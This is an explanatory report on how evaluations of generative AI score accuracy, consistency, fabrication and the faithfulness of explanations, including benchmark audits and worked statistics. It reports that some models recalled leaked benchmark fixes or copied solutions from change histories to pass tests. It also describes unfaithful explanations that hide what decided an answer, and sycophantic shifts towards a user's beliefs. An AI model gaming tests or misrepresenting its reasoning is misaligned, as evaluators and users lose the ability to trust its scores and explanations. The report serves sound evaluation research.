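# How evaluations of generative AI score accuracy, consistency, fabrication and the faithfulness of explanations

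## What the four properties are and what each is checked against

A generative AI model produces new text, images or other content in reply to a request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is used in chatbots. The same model may draft a letter, summarise a news article and answer a medical question, so nobody can list in advance everything it will write. The people who build, buy or regulate these models therefore rely on evaluations, in which they give the model a set of tasks and score its responses.

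Four of the properties that evaluations of generative AI score affect whether a reader can rely on an answer. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, judged against an answer key or a rubric (a written set of marking criteria). *Consistency* is whether the model gives materially the same answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it or asks it at another time. *Fabrication* is false or unsupported content that the model presents as fact. *Explanation faithfulness* is whether the model's explanation reflects what determined its answer.

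### One question, four failures

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether paracetamol or ibuprofen is safer for a patient who wants a tablet for a sore knee and takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The answer key lists paracetamol. Ibuprofen is riskier with warfarin because it also hinders clotting and can make the stomach bleed.

In one reply the model correctly picks paracetamol but gives a backwards reason, that ibuprofen makes blood clot faster and so cancels out the warfarin. A marker who checks only the choice against the key gives full credit, even though the claim about clotting is a fabrication. The explanation may still be faithful, because a wrong association learned in training may have produced the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition, under which a faithful explanation describes how the model decided, whether or not it gives a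 sound argument for the task. A model can also answer wrongly and give a faithful account of the bad reasoning behind its answer, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

Another model picks ibuprofen ten times out of ten, and picks it again when the evaluator rewords the question. Its consistency is perfect and its accuracy on this question is zero. (The reverse cannot happen where a question has only one right answer, since a model that is right every time also gives the same answer every time.)

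A third picks paracetamol and cites a 2019 trial of 1,200 warfarin patients, published in a cardiology journal, that never took place. The made-up trial doesn't affect the accuracy score, and it may not affect the consistency score either, because the model may cite the same trial on every attempt.

The last failure, an unfaithful explanation, is the hardest to see. The patient's question now ends with the remark that a neighbour swears by paracetamol. The model picks paracetamol and gives a correct textbook account of bleeding risk. When the evaluator replaces paracetamol with ibuprofen in that remark and changes nothing else, the model picks ibuprofen. The neighbour's opinion decided the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it. Every sentence of the first explanation is true, so a check for fabrication wouldn't detect the problem, and a consistency test would detect it only if one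 of its rewordings happened to change the remark.

### Explanations: faithful, plausible, grounded

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Self-explanation* is a wider term for any account that a model gives of its own answer, before or after giving it. An explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first, as the notation used by Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* shows. When the explanation comes afterwards, the model first draws an answer *y* to the question *x* with probability p(*y* | *x*), and then an explanation *z* with probability p(*z* | *x*, *y*). With a chain of thought *r*, the model draws *r* from p(*r* | *x*) and then the answer from p(*y* | *x*, *r*), so the reasoning text is part of the input to the answer and may shape it. However, Sun notes that a coherent chain of thought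 may still be a rationalisation of an answer that other factors settled.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical about self-explanations in general. They argue that a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, with no access to information about how it reached its prediction. People's explanations of their own judgements were also found to be largely unreliable when Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

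An explanation's *plausibility* is how convincing it is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness and warn that researchers often conflate the two. They describe a hypothetical system that explains each decision by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users soon do better with this system because a sensible-looking highlight indicates a correct decision, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the system made any decision. So neither user satisfaction nor better user performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for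 the model's reasoning.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a lay reader, while a doctor may spot the flawed step. Some researchers also use the word more broadly. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework for scoring explanations, which it tests on medical questions. The framework includes both correctness and consistency under "plausibility", so a high plausibility score is not equivalent to a high rating by readers.

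"Faithfulness" has a second, equally common meaning, so the two are easily confused. In research on hallucination, the popular word for fabrication, it often means fidelity to a document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues (2024) with distinguishing factuality, which is correctness against the world, from faithfulness, which is adherence to the context. In this report, *grounding* means adherence to a supplied or cited source. Suppose the model receives a hospital leaflet that recommends paracetamol for people on warfarin, and replies "paracetamol, as the leaflet advises". Anyone can check the grounding by comparing the reply with the leaflet. Whether the leaflet decided the answer is a question of explanation faithfulness, and the comparison can't settle it, because the model might have picked paracetamol without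 the leaflet.

### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluations of all four properties share the same basic parts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), provides terms for these parts. The evaluator first settles why the evaluation is needed, then states the *measurement construct*, the capability or concept that the test is meant to measure. A *test item* is one question or problem, and a *trial* is one attempt at it. Evaluators usually run several trials per item because, as the AI developer Anthropic notes in its own definitions, a model's outputs vary from run to run. Some of this variation depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, so evaluators record the settings along with the outputs.

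A *grader* then marks each output. It may be a person, a program that looks for a matching string, or another language model (a *grader model*, which makes marking errors of its own). One output can go to several graders, each looking at a different aspect. Finally a formula turns the marks into a number. With *N* items and *K* trials of each, the simplest formula is an average:

score = (1 / *NK*) × Σᵢ Σₖ *g*(*y*ᵢₖ, *r*ᵢ)

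Here *y*ᵢₖ is the output of trial *k* on item *i*, *r*ᵢ is what the grader compares it with, and *g* is the mark, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model answers the warfarin question correctly in seven trials out of ten, its score on that item is 0.7. Other formulas sum over pairs of answers, or over the separate claims inside one answer. All of them need something to serve as *r*, and the four properties differ most in what an evaluator can use for it.

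### What each score is compared with

For accuracy, *r* is the answer key, or a rubric for open questions. Someone has to write it before the test, but it can then be used to score every model.

Evaluators check consistency by comparing a model's outputs with other outputs from the same model. This requires no answer key, so the score is easy to collect, but it does not show whether the outputs are true. Deciding whether two outputs agree can also be difficult. "Take paracetamol" and "acetaminophen is the safer option" give the same answer, because both names refer to one drug, but a program that matches strings would mark them as different. To judge meaning better, evaluators often use a language model, which is the kind of system they are testing. Shailya and colleagues instead prompt a model five times, measure how similar each explanation is to an expert's, and define stability as 1 minus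 the variance of those five similarities. Their score therefore depends on an answer key, even though consistency can be measured without one. It would also rate five explanations as perfectly stable if they differed from one another but were equally similar to the expert's.

An evaluator checks for fabrication against either a source text or the state of the world, and has to say which. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example in which a model is given the text "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. Its output is that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

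They propose that every test declare three things: a reference world, the facts that count as true for the test; a view, the part of that world relevant to the question; and a conflict policy, the rule for which source to follow when sources disagree. Each claim in an output is then labeled true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, an article reports a company's revenue as $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion. A summary gives the correct revenue but describes the company as exceeding expectations, so it fails. Unknown claims do not count against a model, so this definition is narrower than fabrication as defined above, which also covers statements without support.

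Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on the reference it is checked against. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a published set of test items with a scoring method), checks some answers against the model's training data and treats hallucination and factual error as distinct. By that standard, a model that accurately repeats an outdated medical textbook in its training data has not hallucinated, even though a patient who follows the advice may be harmed.

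Explanation faithfulness has no such reference, because *r* would have to be the process that led to the answer, and nobody observes that process directly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats ground truth as unavailable and defines faithfulness through the model's outward behaviour. Researchers can also compare an explanation with selected internal signals, but Sun observes that a match may capture only part of the computation.

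What evaluators have in place of a reference is indirect evidence, and they need assumptions to connect it to the hidden process. Jacovi and Goldberg found three at work in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more to the decision than others, and each part contributes independently.

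Each assumption allows a kind of test. Under the third, for example, an evaluator can delete the words an explanation presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes. If the stated reason is warfarin, the evaluator removes "warfarin" from the question and asks again.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that any of the three holds for today's language models. Identical inputs can yield different outputs across runs, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter an answer. A model may also keep answering from what it learned in training after the supposedly decisive words are removed. They concede that this last behaviour can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, but it is ambiguous. If the model still picks paracetamol when "warfarin" is missing, the evaluator can't tell from the result alone whether warfarin never mattered or the model fell back on a default for what had become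 a different question.

Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a strict test will eventually find a case where the explanation doesn't match the model's process. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should measure how faithful a method is rather than ask whether it is faithful.

These differences explain much of why the four scores are unequally developed. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that standard measures existed for whether a system's decision is correct, but measures for whether its explanation is correct were still being developed. Five years later, Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Convenience probably widens the gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily and away from what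 they wanted to know. It advises them to check automated marks against human judgement on a sample of outputs. That works for accuracy, and for fabrication if the human has the sources, but not for explanation faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

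## How accuracy is scored

An accuracy score can be misleading even when there is an answer key. The marking method may pass wrong answers or fail right ones, there may be too few questions, the answer key may contain mistakes, and the answers may have been in the model's training data.

### Marking methods and their mistakes

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one of a few listed options, and a program compares the chosen letter with the key. This method gives credit for lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among *c* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*c*. A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test therefore scores about 70%. The method also gives credit for a right letter picked for a bad reason, as in the paracetamol example. It marks a right answer wrong when the program can't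 find the letter in the reply, or when two options are defensible and the key lists only the other one.

When a question has no listed options, the simplest method is exact match, in which a program compares the text of the answer with the text of the key. Lucky guesses become rare, but the program marks "0.5" wrong if the key has "1/2". FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids most of these formatting problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer as a number or a symbolic expression, so a program can compare values instead of text. Only the final answer counts, so a right result from a flawed argument passes. Wrong and missing answers both get zero, so guessing never lowers the score. Technical failures can also get zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath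 Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on 48 problems, three of which Epoch marked as incorrect because the connection to the model kept failing.

Evaluators can score programming tasks by running the model's code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the project's code. It passes if hidden tests that failed before the change now succeed, and other hidden tests confirm that everything else still works. A working solution can still fail, because the project's developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls the function anything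 else fails. Incomplete fixes can also pass, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* shows for some tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks.

Open questions usually need a rubric. A rubric for the warfarin question might give one mark for naming paracetamol, one for mentioning the risk of bleeding and one for telling the patient to check with a pharmacist. A reply that does all three but also recommends a dangerous dose still gets full marks, unless the rubric deducts marks for harmful advice. Sound advice that the rubric doesn't list earns no marks. Evaluators often use a grader model to decide whether a reply meets each criterion.

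### Sampling error

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. A model that scores 90% on it might have scored a little more or less on 198 other questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and measures this uncertainty with the standard error. For answers marked right or wrong, with score *s* on *n* questions, the formula is:

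standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/198) ≈ 0.021

If a model scores 90% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 86% to 94%. The same score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions, would have a standard error of 0.6 points.

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. In reading-comprehension tests, several questions often share one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, one of these tests, the standard error was about three times as large.

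The uncertainty grows when an evaluator compares two models. If both score about 90% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.0 points, so a lead of less than about six points could be chance. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so Miller recommends subtracting their marks question by question. If the marks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.1 points, and a lead of a little over four points is unlikely to be chance. Running each question several times reduces the noise further, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions.

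The usual interval is unreliable on small tests and near the top of the scale. It rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if no doubt remained. They recommend the Wilson interval among other replacements. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

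(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a perfect score on 41 questions, this gives a range from 91% to 100%.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Asking more questions doesn't help if the grader marks them wrongly. To measure how often a grader model does so, evaluators have people mark a sample of the same answers, called a calibration set. If the aim is to detect errors, the grader's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong, and its *specificity* is the share of right answers that it marks as right. A model with a true error rate *e* then has an observed error rate of:

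observed = sensitivity × *e* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *e*)

The first term is the real errors that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *e* gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to grader models:

*e* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

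If a grader catches 90% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of right ones (its specificity), an observed error rate of 20% implies a true rate of (0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6%. An observed rate of 4% implies −1.2%, which is impossible. The grader wrongly fails 5% of right answers, so even a model that made no errors would have an observed rate of about 5%. The 4% may be due to chance, or the grader may wrongly fail a smaller share of this model's right answers than of those in the calibration set. In either case, the evaluator can't tell a model with no errors from a model with a few.

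Lee and colleagues also work out which way the uncorrected score is biased. With the figures above, the grader overstates true error rates below one third and understates those above it, so good models look worse than they are. A model with a true error rate of 2% has an observed rate of 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the answers marked wrong are right.

The corrected figure has its own margin of error, because the calibration set is also a sample. With *n* graded answers, and a calibration set of *m*₀ right answers and *m*₁ wrong ones, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is approximately:

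[observed(1 − observed)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *e*² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With 1,000 graded answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the 17.6% estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Grading an unlimited number of answers would reduce it only to 2.2 points. Adding human-marked right answers to the calibration set would help more, because uncertainty about specificity contributes the most to the standard error.

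Calibrating a grader once and reusing the figures for every model saves money on human marking, but it can rank models wrongly. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a different mix of answers if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly. He measured grader quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 0 for random marking and 1 for perfect marking. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.53 on one small model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Dividing by such a low number magnifies any mistake in the calibration, and in one of his comparisons the shared correction put the worse model ahead with high confidence. In his simulations, when grader quality was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the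 other, the shared correction did more harm than no correction. An evaluator who wants to rank models therefore needs human marks on each model's own answers, at least until tests show the grader is equally reliable on all of them.

### Faulty keys and leaked answers

Even a perfect grader gives wrong marks if the answer key is wrong. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked at the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the task description. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

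The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher, because an audit of failures can't find tasks whose tests pass bad code.

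Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to see what they could recall, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. Such recall helps more when tests are faulty, because a model that has seen the official fix may know a function name that the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's chain of thought mentioned the software version that had introduced it.

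OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Later that year, it audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about another audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%.

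The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which seems too high given the audit. The pipeline flagged 27.4% of tasks as broken, including 4.1 points for tests that check too little, which a model can still pass. If models failed all the other broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%. Either some of those tasks were less broken than the audit judged, or models were getting the missing details elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* supports the second explanation, reporting that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

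In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, changed 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 fixed and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose and the ranking stayed similar. The old scores therefore understated the models' ability but still gave a usable ranking. Comparing a model's score on the old version with a newer model's score on the corrected one exaggerates the progress between them.

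### Current levels and saturation

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath and consists of research-level problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the scores on the corrected version in June 2026 as 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell the best models apart. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, as Epoch discloses. That is a reason for some caution about an OpenAI model's score, though it isn't evidence that the model trained on the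 problems.)

These percentages come from only the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 right answers, 88% to 36 and 75% to about 31. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives Astra a range of 93% to 102%, which is impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 87% to just under 100%. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 in June was about five problems, and if the two scores are treated as independent samples, the gap could be due to chance. The test was too small to separate those two models reliably even before it saturated. A model better than Astra could now solve at most one more problem.

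*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 widely used benchmarks by how tightly the top models' scores cluster. According to a summary of the results in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because new benchmarks also saturate quickly, replacing an old test with a new one may not help for long.

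The faults described above also matter more when scores are near the maximum. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter, for example to rule out weak models, but is less reliable for ranking strong ones.

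## How consistency is scored

Two models can be equally accurate while one answers much more consistently than the other. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested older models on multiple-choice questions from Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, and shuffled the order of the options. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% right, whatever the order. But shuffling changed Llama2-13B-Chat's answer on 61% of the questions and Llama3-8B-Instruct's on only 31%. Accuracy barely changed because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

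Before running a consistency test, the evaluator must decide how the prompts will be related and how their answers should relate. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. Usually the answer should stay the same, for example when the evaluator repeats or rewords a question, shuffles the options, adds an irrelevant opinion or asks again months later. In tests of logical agreement, the questions differ and their answers should be logically compatible.

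### Repeating the same prompt

In the simplest test, the evaluator sends the same prompt several times. *LLM4Trust* (2026) runs each item five times and reports an inconsistency rate, the share of items on which the five outputs are not all identical.

This rate depends on what counts as identical. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions, whose one-letter answers are easy to compare. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares wording. At temperature 0, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and at temperature 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. Many of those texts may have meant the same thing, so the figures don't measure how often the answer changed.

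*PromptResponse* (2026) summarises a study by Atil and colleagues (2025) that reports agreement for both the raw text and the answers extracted from it. The study used settings meant to remove randomness, but accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs across five models and eight tasks. At temperature 0 a model should pick the most likely next word every time, but small rounding differences in the computation can change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely.

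Repeating the prompt months later can also show the effect of changes to the model, because the developer may have altered it under the same product name. The evaluator keeps the prompt and settings fixed, and reports the change in accuracy or the share of answers that differ. According to *PromptResponse*, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had changed over time. Part of any difference is ordinary variation between runs, so the evaluator also needs to know how much the answers vary within a day. Some answers should change, for example after a regulator withdraws a drug.

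### Succeeding on every attempt

Repetition matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a booking system. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a water bottle, and the agent talks to the customer and changes records in a shop's or an airline's database. A program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's messages contain the required information.

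Two measures summarise *k* attempts at a task:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out one working solution from many attempts. pass^k suits customer service, where every attempt affects a real customer.

Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 90% of attempts. Agent A solves the same nine tasks out of ten every time and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 0.90. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. pass@8 reverses the ranking, because A stays at 0.90 and B rises to almost 1. A company that knew which task A fails could give that task to a person, but it couldn't predict which of B's attempts would fail.

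To estimate the measures for a task with *c* successes in *n* trials, Yao and colleagues use these formulas and then average over tasks:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. If agent B succeeds in nine of ten trials, there are 45 ways to choose eight of them, and 9 of those leave out the failure. The estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 0.2, which is well below 0.43. But B would succeed in all ten trials about 35% of the time, and the estimate would then be 1. Over many sets of ten trials, the estimates average 0.43. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give an average of about 0.55, which is too high.

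On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and 61% if it had always solved the same 61% of tasks. The actual figure is between the two, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

Both measures compare results with a correct outcome, so they mix consistency with accuracy. An agent that fails in the same way every time is consistent but has a pass^8 of 0. The simulated customer also words its messages differently in each trial, which may cause some of the failures.

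### Rewording and reordering

A rewording test changes the prompt's phrasing but keeps its meaning. A format test might shuffle the answer options or the worked examples that come before the question. Ganesh and colleagues use two measures for both tests. *Ambiguity* is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers, so the 61% and 31% above are ambiguity scores. *Self-consistency* is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt for a single question lead to the same answer. If nine of ten versions lead to one answer and the tenth to another, the question counts towards ambiguity, and its self-consistency is 36 matching pairs out of 45, or 0.8.

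Because one differing answer is enough to make a question ambiguous, testing more versions of the question can raise ambiguity but never lower it. The inconsistency rate for repeated prompts behaves the same way. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will produce five matching answers about 77% of the time, but ten matching answers only about 60% of the time. Evaluators can therefore compare such scores only if the number of attempts was the same.

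Ganesh and colleagues treat a question as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. On Med-HALT and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, accuracy was typically 25–30%, but models gave stable right answers to only 15–20% of the questions. The other right answers depended on which version of the prompt the model received. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA were mostly stable, as one would expect from such a test. Far more of the wrong answers on Med-HALT varied, which suggests that the models were guessing.

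Random sampling did not affect the results of this study, because the researchers took each answer from the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. When an evaluator samples text, some of the variation would occur even if the prompt stayed the same. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* reports that, for GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was 24% when the prompt was unchanged and 57% when it was altered. An evaluator who looked only at the 57% would wrongly attribute all the variation to the altered prompts.

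A paraphrase may also change the meaning of the question. If it replaces "safer" with "more effective" in the warfarin question, the correct answer may change too. Ganesh and colleagues used an automatic paraphraser for some benchmarks and did not explicitly check that it preserved the meaning, so those results may overstate inconsistency. They also tested models that look up documents before answering, and found that rewording a question often changed which document the search returned. The returned document changed more often for questions with unstable answers.

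### Framing and the user's beliefs

A framing test keeps the question the same and changes context that should not affect the answer, such as the neighbour's opinion of paracetamol. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's views. The usual test, as Pres and colleagues describe it, varies only the user's stated preference and measures how far the answers move towards it. The direction matters because random variation would not consistently shift answers towards the user's opinion.

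Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can separate what a user believes from what is true. Their benchmark, KaBLE, uses 1,000 sentences, half true and half false, in each of 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. In one task the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The options are yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. Across 15 models, all now old, accuracy was 92.1% when X was true and 54.4% when it was false. Accuracy was 80.7% when the false belief was someone else's.

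KaBLE has an answer key, so each of these figures is an accuracy score. The gap between the first two measures consistency, because whether X is true should not affect the answer. A later version of the study covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for earlier models. When the false belief was someone else's, accuracy dropped by 15.5% in the earlier models and 1.6% in the newer ones.

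The gap also depends on the verb. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on the same task with 18 expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember" and −14 points with "seriously doubt". When the user stated their confidence as a percentage, the five largest models did well on false statements up to "80% confident", but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points at "100% confident". Shuffling the options did not remove the gap, so a preference for the first option can't explain it.

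Nguyen and Salim propose that the models check whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. This would also explain the reversed gap, since a model that checks the facts will more readily agree that the user doubts X when X is false. To test this, they added an instruction that forbade fact-checking. Accuracy on false statements, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37.2%. The models could evidently do much of the task but were often answering the wrong question. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models, so their results don't show how large the gap is in the leading models of 2026.

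### Logical agreement

To test logical agreement, the evaluator asks different questions whose answers constrain each other. For example, the evaluator might ask whether paracetamol is safer than ibuprofen for someone taking warfarin, and then whether ibuprofen is safer than paracetamol for the same person. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, whichever drug is safer. The score is the share of pairs of related questions whose answers don't contradict each other.

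Pres and colleagues score a pair of questions 0 if the model's answers are consistent with each other and −1 if they aren't. Any pair of unrelated questions also scores 0, so including such pairs in the average inflates the score.

It can be difficult to decide which answers are consistent with each other. In one example, the rule requires a model to call one of two contradictory statements true and the other false. This works only if one of the statements has to be true. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Paris" and "Sherlock Holmes lives in Rome" contradict each other but are both false, so a model that correctly rejected both would fail. A looser rule penalises a model only for calling both statements true, but a model that answers "I don't know" to everything would never be penalised.

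### Using disagreement to detect fabrication

A model that makes up an answer may make up a different one next time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this inconsistency to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

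Their method first samples ten answers to the same question. A language model then sorts the answers into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital. The last step computes the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

semantic entropy = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

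In the simpler version of the method, *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in cluster *i*. (The standard version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the texts, which not every developer discloses.) If ten samples fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the result is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

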